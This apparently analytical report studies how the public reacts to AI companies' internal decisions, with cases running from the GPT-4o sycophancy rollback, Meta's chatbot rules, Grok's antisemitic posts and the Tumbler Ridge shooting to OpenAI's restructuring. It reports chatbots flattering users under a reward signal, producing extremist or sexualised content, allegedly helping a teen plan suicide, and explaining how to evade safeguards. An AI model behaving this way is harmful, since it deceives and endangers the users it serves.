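Unlike employees, who can see an AI company's conduct for themselves, the public usually learns about its internal decisions only after its product has upset or harmed someone. By then it is hard to tell anger at the decision from anger at the product. The order of events helps separate the two. People who react before the decision is public must be reacting to the product. If the product's fault was already public and the reaction grew when the decision came out, the decision probably contributed to that growth.

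### The Sky voice

In May 2024, OpenAI demonstrated improved voices for ChatGPT. One of them, Sky, reminded many listeners of the actor Scarlett Johansson, who had played an AI assistant in the 2013 film *Her*. Altman posted the single word "her" in response to the demonstration. OpenAI withdrew Sky on 19 May. The next day, Johansson alleged that OpenAI had copied her voice after she refused Altman's request to license it. She said the company had withdrawn Sky "reluctantly", after letters from her lawyers, according to Fortune (2024). Altman told Fortune that OpenAI had cast a different actor as Sky before approaching Johansson, and he apologised to Johansson for not communicating better.

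The evidence mostly supports Altman on the casting. A Washington Post investigation, reprinted in The Spokesman-Review as *OpenAI didn’t copy Scarlett Johansson’s voice for ChatGPT, records show*, found that OpenAI had hired the Sky actor months before Altman contacted Johansson, and that the casting call did not ask for a Johansson soundalike. In recordings of the actor's first voice test, her natural voice sounded identical to Sky. Some of the documents came from OpenAI, which had an interest in the result, but casting directors and the actor's agent gave the same account. IT Brew's *Synthetic media expert finds no voice match* (2024) reported an analysis that also counted against cloning.

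It is less clear whether OpenAI wanted the voice to resemble Johansson's. Altman had approached her in September 2023 and again two days before the demonstration, and an intellectual property lawyer told the Post that OpenAI would have to explain those approaches. Using a different actor is not a complete defence. In the 1980s, the singer Bette Midler won a case against Ford, which had hired an impersonator for its advertisements after she turned the company down.

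Sky had been available in ChatGPT since September 2023. The demonstration and Johansson's account of what had happened in private were new in May, and the public quickly took her side. People were therefore reacting mainly to OpenAI's conduct, but they did so before seeing the casting records. Anyone who stopped trusting OpenAI because they believed it had cloned her voice should have revised that judgement when the records came out two days later, but nobody seems to have measured how many did.

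### The flattering update and the GPT-5 launch

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, the company had noticed a problem. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

OpenAI described the decision behind the release a few days later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). During training, reward signals score a model's answers, and the model becomes more likely to give the kinds of answers that score well. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

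Before the release, automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but they did not specifically identify flattery. OpenAI had no release test for flattery, even though its staff had discussed the risk for some time. Managers chose to rely on the favourable results over the expert testers' impressions, a decision the company described as "the wrong call."

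Technical readers disagreed about how bad the decision was. Software developer Simon Willison thought the biggest mistake was trusting the numbers over the testers (Willison, 2025). Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, was more sympathetic because strange models are common during development and relying on a feeling seems risky. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* took the testers' comments as a sign that OpenAI had released the update too early.

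OpenAI withdrew the update before outsiders knew about the testers, so the first and most consequential response was to the product itself. OpenAI voluntarily admitted an error of judgement, not dishonesty, which should count in its favour. It also promised to block future releases over problems such as flattery or deception, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions. Outsiders can't easily check that promise because they seldom learn which releases a company has blocked.

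The launch of GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 is a useful comparison because it disappointed many users but involved hardly any scandal. OpenAI removed GPT-4o and other older models from ChatGPT the same day. Many users found GPT-5 colder, and a fault in the system that chose which model would answer made it seem, as Altman put it, "way dumber". Within about a day, OpenAI agreed to restore GPT-4o for paying subscribers. Altman later told reporters that the company had "totally screwed up" parts of the launch.

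Users complained about a product they used every day, and OpenAI responded by changing it. Users can therefore force a quick reversal without any revelation about a company's conduct. The damage does not seem to have lasted. By OpenAI's own count, ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users at the time of the launch and 800 million two months later. Pessianzadeh and colleagues' Reddit data stop in June 2025, so they can't show whether the disappointment also made people trust OpenAI less.

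### Meta's rules for chatbots

Two 2025 reports about Meta come closer to an experiment, because they concerned similar behaviour by its chatbots less than four months apart. In April, the Wall Street Journal reported that the chatbots had held sexually explicit conversations with users, including minors. In August, Reuters published internal Meta rules that had allowed some behaviour of this kind.

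Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal responded to the April report with a letter, published by Senator Blackburn's office (2025). The South Carolina Attorney General (2025) responded with another in May. A Meta spokesperson called the way the Journal used the chatbots "so manufactured that it's not just fringe, it's hypothetical", according to Storyboard18's *US Senators slam Meta over AI chatbots’ sexually explicit interactions with minors* (2025).

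The August report made that defence much harder to sustain. Reuters had obtained a document of more than 200 pages, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which set out what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training Meta's chatbots. It permitted the chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", but forbade describing children under 13 as sexually desirable. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the rules. Global News carries the full Reuters article under the title *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*.

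Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called them "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and admitted that Meta had enforced those policies inconsistently. Stone's description of the passages is hard to reconcile with the list of people who had approved the document. Meta declined to provide the revised version, so outsiders could not verify the correction.

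The day after the Reuters report, Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation. Hawley (2025) demanded every draft of the rules, records of harm to minors and records of what Meta had told regulators, and asked "who decided, when, why". Senator Ed Markey, who had already urged Meta to keep minors away from its chatbots, wrote to the company that its failure was "most evident" from its internal standards. According to BABL AI's *Senator Hawley Opens Probe Into Meta’s AI Policies Following Child Safety Concerns*, a letter from 44 state attorneys general followed, and in late August Meta announced that it would train its chatbots not to discuss self-harm, eating disorders or sexual content with teenagers.

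A few officials wrote letters in spring, and by the end of August there was a Senate investigation and a change of policy. The most obvious change in between was the document, which showed that the company had approved the behaviour. This is the best evidence among the product controversies that revealing the decision behind a fault can provoke a stronger reaction than the fault itself.

The comparison is still imperfect. In their April letter, the senators had already mentioned internal warnings and a decision to loosen the rules, so the first report was not purely about the product. Officials may also have lost patience by the second report. On the day it reported the rules, Reuters also published the story of a 76-year-old man who died after setting out to meet a Meta chatbot he believed was a real woman.

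The case also shows a risk of writing rules down. A company that left such questions to individual contractors might have produced the same conversations without having a document to leak. Willison called the contents grim but observed that documents like this are some of the best descriptions of how AI systems can be expected to behave, and he wanted companies to publish more of them.

### Grok and low expectations

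xAI offered something close to the opposite case, a company whose owner openly advertised looser limits. On 8 July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic messages on Musk's social network X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts and apologised four days later for the chatbot's "horrific behavior". It explained that an update had brought old instructions back into use for 16 hours, including one telling Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, and that these had led it to echo extremist posts by users.

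The scandal revealed little hidden conduct, because Musk had complained publicly that chatbots were too politically correct and xAI published many of Grok's instructions online. People reacted to Grok's posts. Despite the scandal, the US Defense Department announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million on 14 July, alongside similar ones for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

The second, more serious scandal began in late December 2025, when users of X started asking Grok to alter photographs of real people, mostly women but also children, to show them in revealing clothes or sexual poses. Grok often produced the images. On 9 January 2026, X limited the public image tool to paying subscribers. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and authorities in Britain, California and the European Union opened investigations. In mid-January, X said it would stop Grok from editing pictures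 of real people to show them in revealing clothing.

xAI had offered a "spicy" mode for making suggestive images since the previous summer, so its permissiveness was no secret either. Regulators acted because of the pictures, without needing a leaked document. Some of the pictures were potentially illegal whatever xAI had promised about safety, and having promised little gave the company no protection.

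A company that people already distrust has less trust to lose, so Grok's behaviour may have changed fewer minds about xAI than similar behaviour by Claude would have changed about Anthropic. No survey measured people's trust in xAI just before and just after either Grok scandal, so this is untested.

### Lawsuits over ChatGPT and suicide

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and Altman in August, alleging that ChatGPT had discouraged him from confiding in his family and had helped him plan his death. They also alleged that OpenAI had moved up the May 2024 launch of GPT-4o to beat a Google event by a day, squeezing months of planned safety testing into one week. Plaintiffs filed seven more lawsuits in November 2025, four of them over suicides, also alleging a rushed release.

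OpenAI expressed sympathy and acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. It introduced parental controls in September. In court that November, it denied responsibility for Raine's death, arguing that he had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help.

The Washington Post had already reported in July 2024 on the one-week testing. OpenAI said then that it had not cut corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams. Senators wrote to the company about its safety practices that month, but the claim attracted much more attention a year later, after a family connected it to their son's death. The alleged decision was the same both times, so the death must account for most of the difference in attention.

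The lawsuits used the testing claim to argue that the death was foreseeable. Senator Hawley argued similarly when he extended his investigation from Meta to several other companies after a hearing in September 2025. He called the harms "the predictable result" of putting engagement ahead of children's safety, but said he was acting because "children are dead" (Senator Hawley's office, *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies*, 2025).

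The rushed testing in May 2024 may not explain the deaths, because a longer test might also have left out the long, intimate conversations in which the safeguards weakened. After the flattery episode, OpenAI wrote that people's use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice had not been a primary focus, and that it had seen less of this use a year earlier. If so, the testers might have missed the problem even with several months. The rushed schedule would then be weaker evidence about the cause of the deaths, but it would still be relevant to whether OpenAI tested its models as carefully as it said.

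### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Ten days later, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI staff had flagged her ChatGPT account in June 2025. OpenAI confirmed to Bloomberg that it had detected and banned the account without telling the police (*OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting*, 2026).

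O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, gave the company's version of events in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. An automated system had detected Van Rootselaar's first account and passed it to human reviewers. OpenAI found no "credible and imminent planning", so the case did not meet its threshold for contacting the police. Van Rootselaar then opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the police had named her.

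What happened during the review is still in dispute. The Journal reported that about a dozen employees discussed alerting the police and that management decided against it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. In a lawsuit filed in California in September, British Columbia alleged that the review team had recommended a referral and that the company's leaders refused (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). Other plaintiffs say two reviewers believed the shooter posed a credible threat. No court has tested these claims. If they are true, OpenAI overruled its own specialists; otherwise, it applied a cautious rule that had a terrible outcome in this case.

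A decision not to call the police looks worse after a massacre than it did beforehand. Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI reviewed 1,000 accounts as worrying as the attacker's, and that five belonged to people who would go on to attack someone. Referring all 1,000 to the police would include 995 people who would not. A company could refuse to do that in good faith, to protect its users' privacy. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026), the law professor Michael Geist argued for openness about companies' practices instead of more reporting to the police. The five attacks would still matter enormously, so the right threshold for referral depends on how well reviewers can identify the dangerous cases and whether managers listen to them.

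OpenAI met officials from British Columbia the day after the shooting and did not mention the banned account, according to a provincial statement reported in The Post Millennial's *OpenAI failed to disclose Canadian trans shooter's ChatGPT history*, though it asked for help contacting the police the day after that. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun refining its referral criteria "several months ago", and that it would have reported the account under the new rules. Global News repeatedly asked when the changes had taken effect and got no answer. The date matters because, if OpenAI had changed its criteria before February, it could have used them to recheck accounts it had already banned. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that in March Solomon asked OpenAI to apply the new criteria to every message it had flagged in the past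 year.

As soon as OpenAI's decision became known, Solomon summoned the company's representatives to Ottawa, and ministers threatened to legislate if it did not change its safety protocols, The Logic reported. Altman apologised to the town in April for not alerting the police. The province's premier, David Eby, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient", according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police*. By November, OpenAI faced 41 lawsuits. It asked a judge to dismiss them all, arguing that it had no duty to warn the police and that the US Constitution's protection of free speech covers conversations with chatbots, according to McIntyre (2026), in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*.

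A company can sincerely apologize for failing to warn and still argue that it had no legal duty to do so, since people often regret not doing things the law didn't require. But the families may see the legal argument as a retreat from the apology. Eby also accused OpenAI of walking away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026).

OpenAI also tried to keep the conversations secret, citing British Columbia's privacy law and the police investigation. On 3 December, a federal judge ordered it to release most of them on 8 December, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The judge noted that the police had not asked for secrecy and that the province opposed it. The case had begun with OpenAI's silence, but she also described ChatGPT's own replies as a central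 issue. Mother Jones had reported that the chatbot praised a homemade ammunition device and explained how to get around its safeguards.

### Severity and blame

The cases differ in what people knew when they first reacted.

| Case | What people first reacted to | What came out later | Response to the later information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sky voice | Johansson's account of OpenAI's conduct | Casting records that mostly support OpenAI | Not measured |
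| GPT-4o flattery | The chatbot's answers | Managers had overruled testers' doubts | Criticism from specialists, after the rollback |
| GPT-5 launch | A colder model and the loss of older ones | Very little | None to speak of |
| Meta's chatbots | Sexual conversations with minors | Staff had approved rules allowing romantic ones | Senate investigation and changed training |
| Grok, both scandals | Antisemitic posts, then sexualised images | Little that xAI had hidden | Official action had already followed the images |
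| Suicide lawsuits | Deaths, and a claim of rushed testing already public | Further allegations in court | Hard to separate from the deaths |
| Tumbler Ridge | The killings, with no known link to ChatGPT | OpenAI had banned the account and not told the police | Ministers' demands, an apology and 41 lawsuits |

Every case that led to a major official investigation or a large group of lawsuits involved harm to children or loss of life. The second Grok scandal shows that such harm can be enough without a damaging internal document. The GPT-4o admission shows that an exposed decision may have little effect when the harm seems modest and the company has already fixed the problem.

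Public knowledge of the internal decision seems to matter most for blame. Before 20 February, few people had reason to connect OpenAI with the deaths in Tumbler Ridge. Meta could dismiss its chatbots' behaviour as the product of contrived tests until Reuters showed that staff had approved it. In both cases, the new information showed that employees had considered beforehand something the company might otherwise have called unforeseeable. The severity of the harm probably determined how angry people were, but how much of that anger they directed at the company depended on the decision.

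These reactions came mostly from officials, lawyers and journalists, who have their own reasons to pursue internal documents. Plaintiffs need evidence of negligence, and senators can demand a company's records more easily than they can change its chatbot. Their interest doesn't show that ordinary users cared as much about the companies' decisions. Users' own choices, such as the app removals that followed OpenAI's Pentagon agreement in early 2026, are better evidence of how much they cared.

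## OpenAI's restructuring and the Musk trial, 2024 to 2026

The dispute over OpenAI's legal structure arose from how the company was governed, not from a faulty chatbot or an injured user. In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to end its nonprofit's control of the business, the safeguard on which its other founding promises depended. Former employees objected, two state attorneys general pressed the company to keep a version of that control, and several OpenAI leaders testified under oath in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk.

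### The plan to end nonprofit control

OpenAI (2024) proposed turning its capped-profit company into a public benefit corporation that would issue ordinary shares and run the business. The nonprofit would receive shares at a value set by independent financial advisers, and would hire staff for charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. It would have been one of the richest charities in history, but would have had no authority over how OpenAI built or released its models.

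OpenAI's main reason for restructuring was to raise money. In 2019 it had estimated that building AGI would take about $10 billion, but by 2024 large companies were investing hundreds of billions in AI, and investors putting in such sums wanted conventional shares. The Wall Street Journal later reported that OpenAI could lose $20 billion of a $40 billion funding round if it did not restructure by the end of 2025. OpenAI also complained that its structure did not let the board directly consider the interests of those financing the mission, a restriction it had presented as a safeguard in 2019.

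Miles Brundage, who had left OpenAI two months earlier, saw "red flags" in the plan, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024). He worried that a well-funded charity alongside the company would let it become a normal business. He thought the nonprofit's mission had to govern product decisions, including pricing and safety measures.

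The plan also removed the cap on investors' returns. How this affects the nonprofit, which eventually received a 26% stake, depends on how much money OpenAI makes. As a rough illustration, suppose the caps would have let investors and staff take $1 trillion in total. If OpenAI paid out $1 trillion, the nonprofit would get nothing under the cap and $260 billion from its stake. If OpenAI paid out $10 trillion, the nonprofit would get $9 trillion under the cap and $2.6 trillion from its stake. The new arrangement is therefore better for the nonprofit unless OpenAI becomes enormously profitable, which is the outcome the cap was designed for.

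### The former employees' brief

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Greg Brockman in 2024, alleging they had betrayed the nonprofit he helped found. In April 2025, 12 former employees asked the judge to let them file a brief in the case, as Goldman reported in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit* (2025). Most of them, including Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders and Rosie Campbell, had worked on AI safety or policy.

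The former employees argued that nonprofit control had been central to OpenAI's mission and recruiting. The Decoder reported that some staff had turned down offers from Google and Anthropic because they believed the nonprofit's oversight would keep development ethical. If so, the promise of nonprofit control had helped OpenAI hire people, and dropping it was more than a change of strategy. OpenAI replied that the nonprofit "isn't going anywhere" and that Anthropic and xAI were also public benefit corporations. The reply did not address the former employees' fear that the nonprofit would lose control of the company.

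Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, added a three-page declaration. He called Altman "a person of low integrity" who had lied to employees about how much he knew about the exit agreements. He inferred that Altman was probably also lying about other things, including OpenAI's commitment to its Charter. Markov had come to see the Charter as a "smoke screen" to attract idealistic staff.

Markov's reasoning shows how a revelation about one matter can destroy trust in unrelated promises. His conclusion depends on what Altman knew, which the exit papers do not settle. Markov had also moved to Anthropic, a competitor. But he told Goldman that much of his life savings was in OpenAI equity, so he stood to lose a lot of money if Musk won. That makes it more likely that he believed what he wrote.

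Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers rejected the brief. She said it made factual assertions and did not help with the legal issues she then had to decide. The former employees' account therefore reached the public and the attorneys general without being tested in cross-examination.

### A partial reversal

Later in April, more than 30 experts, including nine former OpenAI employees, urged the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene, according to Goldman (2025). Both officials had power over the plan because their states supervise charities, and OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation with its assets in California.

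On 5 May 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. The business would still become a public benefit corporation and drop its cap on returns. Board chair Bret Taylor said the directors had decided to keep the nonprofit in control after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the two attorneys general. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes the change as following "engagement and prompting" by the two offices.

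Investors accepted the compromise. Altman said it worked "well enough for investors that they're happy to continue to fund us", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI to File Scaled-Back Restructuring That Keeps Nonprofit in Charge*. He also said SoftBank had reaffirmed a commitment of up to $30 billion, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures as public benefit corporation under non-profit control* (2025). OpenAI's need for capital may have justified ordinary shares, but it evidently did not require ending the nonprofit's control, which the December plan had presented as part of the same package.

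### The OpenAI Files and the subpoenas

In June 2025, two watchdog groups, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, published *The OpenAI Files*, an online collection of concerns about OpenAI's governance, leadership and culture. It drew mostly on earlier journalism, public documents and former employees' statements. It made the record easier to search, but the accusations it repeated are not additional evidence.

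OpenAI's lawyers then served subpoenas on at least seven nonprofits that had criticised the company, including the Midas Project. A subpoena is a legal demand for documents or testimony. Tyler Johnston, who ran the Midas Project, said OpenAI wanted to know which journalists, congressional offices and former employees his group had talked to about the restructuring. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said in October that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home with a subpoena that also covered Encode's work on California's SB 53.

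Jason Kwon replied that OpenAI wanted to find out whether Musk was behind the groups. OpenAI had some reason to ask Encode, which had filed a brief supporting Musk's attempt to block the restructuring. Parties to a lawsuit also routinely demand documents from outsiders. It is harder to see why OpenAI needed a small charity's contacts with reporters, or its messages about a state bill, to test Musk's influence. A small group has to spend time and money on lawyers to answer such a demand, even if it hands over nothing.

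Joshua Achiam, who then led OpenAI's mission alignment team, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great", and acknowledged that he might be risking his career. He added that OpenAI should not become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". Achiam, who stayed at the company, was neither a former employee with a grievance nor employed by a rival, so his unease is unusually good evidence of how the subpoenas looked from inside. His sense of risk also suggests that colleagues who agreed with him might have kept quiet.

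### What the attorneys general secured

The two states let the restructuring go ahead in October 2025 after OpenAI accepted about 20 conditions. Several concern the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee, a group of directors who review how OpenAI develops and releases models. The terms below come from the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). Most of the facts on compliance come from Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign against the restructuring, and from the equally critical *OpenAI Report Card* (2026). Calvin is one of the campaign's authors.

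| Subject | What OpenAI agreed | Public evidence by autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them | Still in force, but 9 of the nonprofit's 11 directors also sit on the company's board |
| Safety decisions | The company's directors must consider only the mission, and not shareholders' profits | The rule is in the company's charter; outsiders cannot see how directors apply it |
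| Releases | The committee can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it | The committee's chair testified about two formal delays |
| Separate directors | The chair and at least one other director must sit only on the nonprofit's board within a year | The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline |
| Resources | The company must supply staff and services that the nonprofit reasonably needs | No public sign of staff dedicated to oversight |

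On paper, the rule on safety decisions goes further than a public benefit corporation's usual duty to balance mission and profit. But OpenAI has not published the contract that gives the committee its approval rights, or said which decisions it counts as safety and security decisions. The nonprofit also keeps control only while it holds its special shares, and the nonprofit's board decides whether to give them up. Most of those directors also serve the company, so the same people could be acting for both the nonprofit and the company in that decision. They would have to give California 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control.

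Besides protecting the mission, the agreement commits OpenAI to keep reducing risks to teenagers. The attorneys general had written to the company in September 2025 about the deaths of young users. Their main demands were about a governance promise, but by the end of the negotiations they were also concerned about harm from the product.

### What the safety committee had done

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Some evidence became public seven months later, on 12 May 2026, when Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, testified in Musk's case. Not For Private Gain quotes him as recalling "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the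 committee's requests for information had also delayed models on many other occasions, and he reported no pushback from the company.

Kolter's testimony is some of the best evidence in OpenAI's favour. He was under oath, Musk's lawyers could question him, and critics of the company accept that his account shows the committee has used its powers. A committee that existed only for appearances would have had little reason to delay anything. However, it is unclear from his testimony which models were delayed, for how long, and whether the delays led to any safety improvements. These details matter because a week's wait for missing paperwork would be much less reassuring than a month spent fixing a dangerous model.

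Taylor's testimony was less helpful to OpenAI. When asked whether the nonprofit had staff working on safety research, he replied that it was a "grantmaking organization" and that the public benefit corporation "ensures safety". He may only have meant that the company employs the researchers, but Not For Private Gain took the answer as a sign that OpenAI's leaders do not see the nonprofit as an overseer. That would be worrying because Taylor chairs both boards.

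### Sworn evidence about candour

Much of what the lawsuit revealed about honesty came out before the trial. In October 2025, Ilya Sutskever testified about a 52-page memo he had written for OpenAI's independent directors before they dismissed Altman. The memo accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Sutskever confirmed that he had believed this and had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year.

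In the same testimony, Sutskever said that most of the memo's screenshots had come from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, and that he had not checked some of the stories with the people involved. He had come to realise that he knew some things only at second hand. He also thought the board had rushed the dismissal because its members were inexperienced. So the memo proves that OpenAI's chief scientist believed Altman was dishonest, but it is weaker evidence for the individual incidents it describes.

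Brockman's notes are harder to explain away because he wrote them for himself. In November 2017, while the founders were arguing with Musk about the company's future, he wrote that he did not want to say they were committed to the nonprofit, because if they became a for-profit three months later, "then it was a lie". Gonzalez Rogers cited the notes in January 2026 when she sent the case to a jury. OpenAI replied that Musk had taken them out of context, and that the founders had been discussing how to respond to his demands for control. That context makes the notes less damning, but they still show that one founder saw a risk of misleading a donor.

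Other evidence contradicted Musk. He accused Altman and Brockman of turning OpenAI into a moneymaking venture without his knowledge, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). But Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the founders had agreed by 2017 that they needed a for-profit arm, and that Musk left the board in 2018 after the others refused to give him control of it. He had given $38 million, which OpenAI's lawyers said came without conditions.

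The case also exposed the financial interests of OpenAI's leaders. *OpenAI Report Card*, citing a court filing, puts Altman's stakes in companies that had dealt with OpenAI at more than $2 billion, including about $1.7 billion in the fusion company Helion Energy, which was in talks to sell power to OpenAI. Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo also held shares in the chipmaker Cerebras, which won a $20 billion OpenAI contract about two months after the settlement with the attorneys general.

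Altman had told the US Senate in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI. A listener could reasonably have concluded that he had no financial interest in its decisions, but the filing shows that he did. *OpenAI Report Card* calls these deals "self-dealing", but owning shares in a supplier does not prove that someone steered a contract to it. Whether the deals were self-dealing depends on who took part in each decision and whether the terms were fair.

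### The New Yorker's investigation

Three weeks before the trial, The New Yorker published a 16,000-word investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. Farrow said they had interviewed more than 100 people and reviewed previously undisclosed internal memos, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*. They also looked at how Altman presents OpenAI to regulators and world leaders, which they discussed in a podcast with Klonick (2026), *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz*.

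Sutskever's memos appear in both the magazine and the court record, so the two are not separate confirmations of what he alleged. The magazine's most useful addition was the material Dario Amodei compiled, because he left OpenAI almost three years before the board dismissed Altman. Amodei and Sutskever now run competing companies, but they wrote their accounts while they still worked at OpenAI, so commercial rivalry can't explain them, although personal rivalry might.

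Sworn evidence is generally stronger than a leak. Witnesses risk prosecution if they lie, and the other side can challenge them and produce the rest of a document if an extract misleads. A journalist can talk to people whom neither side would call as witnesses, but readers cannot question those people. Lawsuits can also distort the evidence. Musk runs a rival AI company and wanted to force Altman and Brockman out, so his lawyers looked for the most damaging messages in years of correspondence. Almost any company would look worse after that kind of search. This objection is weakest against what people wrote at the time without expecting an audience, or conceded against their own interests.

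The record makes it considerably more likely that Altman misled colleagues, because senior people who worked closely with him reached that view years apart. The record provides less evidence about whether any particular safety test was sound, and Kolter's testimony suggests that at least one check on releases was working.

### The verdict

The three-week trial ended on 18 May 2026. A nine-person advisory jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The judge agreed and dismissed the case, including a claim against Microsoft for aiding OpenAI. Musk had wanted up to $150 billion paid to the nonprofit. His lawyer promised to appeal.

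The jury found only that Musk had missed a three-year deadline to sue. It did not rule on whether OpenAI had broken its founding promises, as Goldman noted in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI's lead lawyer nevertheless said the finding confirmed that the suit was a "hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor". The finding does count slightly against Musk's story of a secret betrayal, since it implies that he had noticed the conduct he complained of by 2021. The former employees who said they had joined because of the nonprofit were not parties to the case, and the verdict did not address their complaint.

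### Investors, staff and customers

Investors showed no sign of pulling back. Despite the magazine article and the trial, the value of the nonprofit's interest in OpenAI rose by about a fifth between the end of 2025 and September 2026, to close to $200 billion, though rising prices for AI companies in general could explain the increase. The verdict also removed an obstacle to a stock market listing, according to Semafor, and OpenAI filed confidentially for one the next month. In September, Altman ruled out a listing in 2026, citing concerns about AI safety rather than the trial, Fortune reported.

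Officials reacted more strongly to Altman's investments. The House Oversight Committee opened an inquiry in May 2026, and ten state attorneys general asked the SEC to examine his business dealings before any listing.

Most of the known objections from staff came from people who had already left, with Achiam a rare exception. OpenAI still hired far more researchers and engineers than it lost in 2025, the year of the brief and the subpoenas. Customers seem to have taken even less notice of the restructuring. By the company's own count, ChatGPT had about 300 million weekly users when OpenAI announced its plan in December 2024, and more than twice as many by October 2025. Some users may have left in protest, but they must have been few compared with the number who joined.

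## The Pentagon dispute and the users who switched, early 2026

ChatGPT's users took little notice of the fight over OpenAI's legal structure. But on 28 February 2026, people in the United States uninstalled the app almost four times as often as the day before, although ChatGPT itself had not changed. OpenAI had just agreed to supply the US military with models for classified work, hours after the government punished Anthropic for insisting on two limits.

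### The refusal and the retaliation

Anthropic was the first frontier developer to put its models on the US government's classified networks, according to *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). Its contracts had never covered mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement. In early 2026, the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, insisted AI suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. Scientific American reported that a senior official had told Axios the government would make Anthropic "pay a price" for resisting.

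Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused on 26 February. He objected to surveillance that the law already allows. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He thought autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence, but he objected to them for now because current AI models were, in his view, too unreliable to control them.

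According to DW, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the military had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that worked without human involvement. The two sides were therefore arguing mostly about who would set the limits and how to word them. Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that the department's latest offer came with "legalese that would allow those safeguards to be disregarded at will".

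On 27 February, President Trump called Anthropic a "Radical Left AI company" and ordered federal agencies to phase out its technology within six months. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he was designating the company a supply-chain risk, a label usually applied to firms with ties to foreign adversaries, according to *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). In March, a federal judge blocked the ban and called it "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's Claude Sees Record Subscriber Growth*.

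### OpenAI's agreement and its amendment

Sam Altman had publicly supported Anthropic's position. Hours after Hegseth's announcement, he said OpenAI had reached its own agreement with the Pentagon, with the same core limits. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) claimed that the deal had more guardrails than any previous one for classified work, including Anthropic's. OpenAI would run the models only in the cloud, control its safety filters and involve security-cleared staff. OpenAI argued that fully autonomous weapons would need a model running on the weapon itself, which the deal did not allow.

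The published contract language permitted use for "all lawful purposes". It barred the models from directing autonomous weapons wherever law or department policy required human control, and from "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, as defined by existing law. These clauses largely restated rules the military already had to follow, so they did not cover Amodei's example, personal data that the government can legally buy. OpenAI replied that the contract cited the laws as they then stood, so the limits would hold even if the laws changed.

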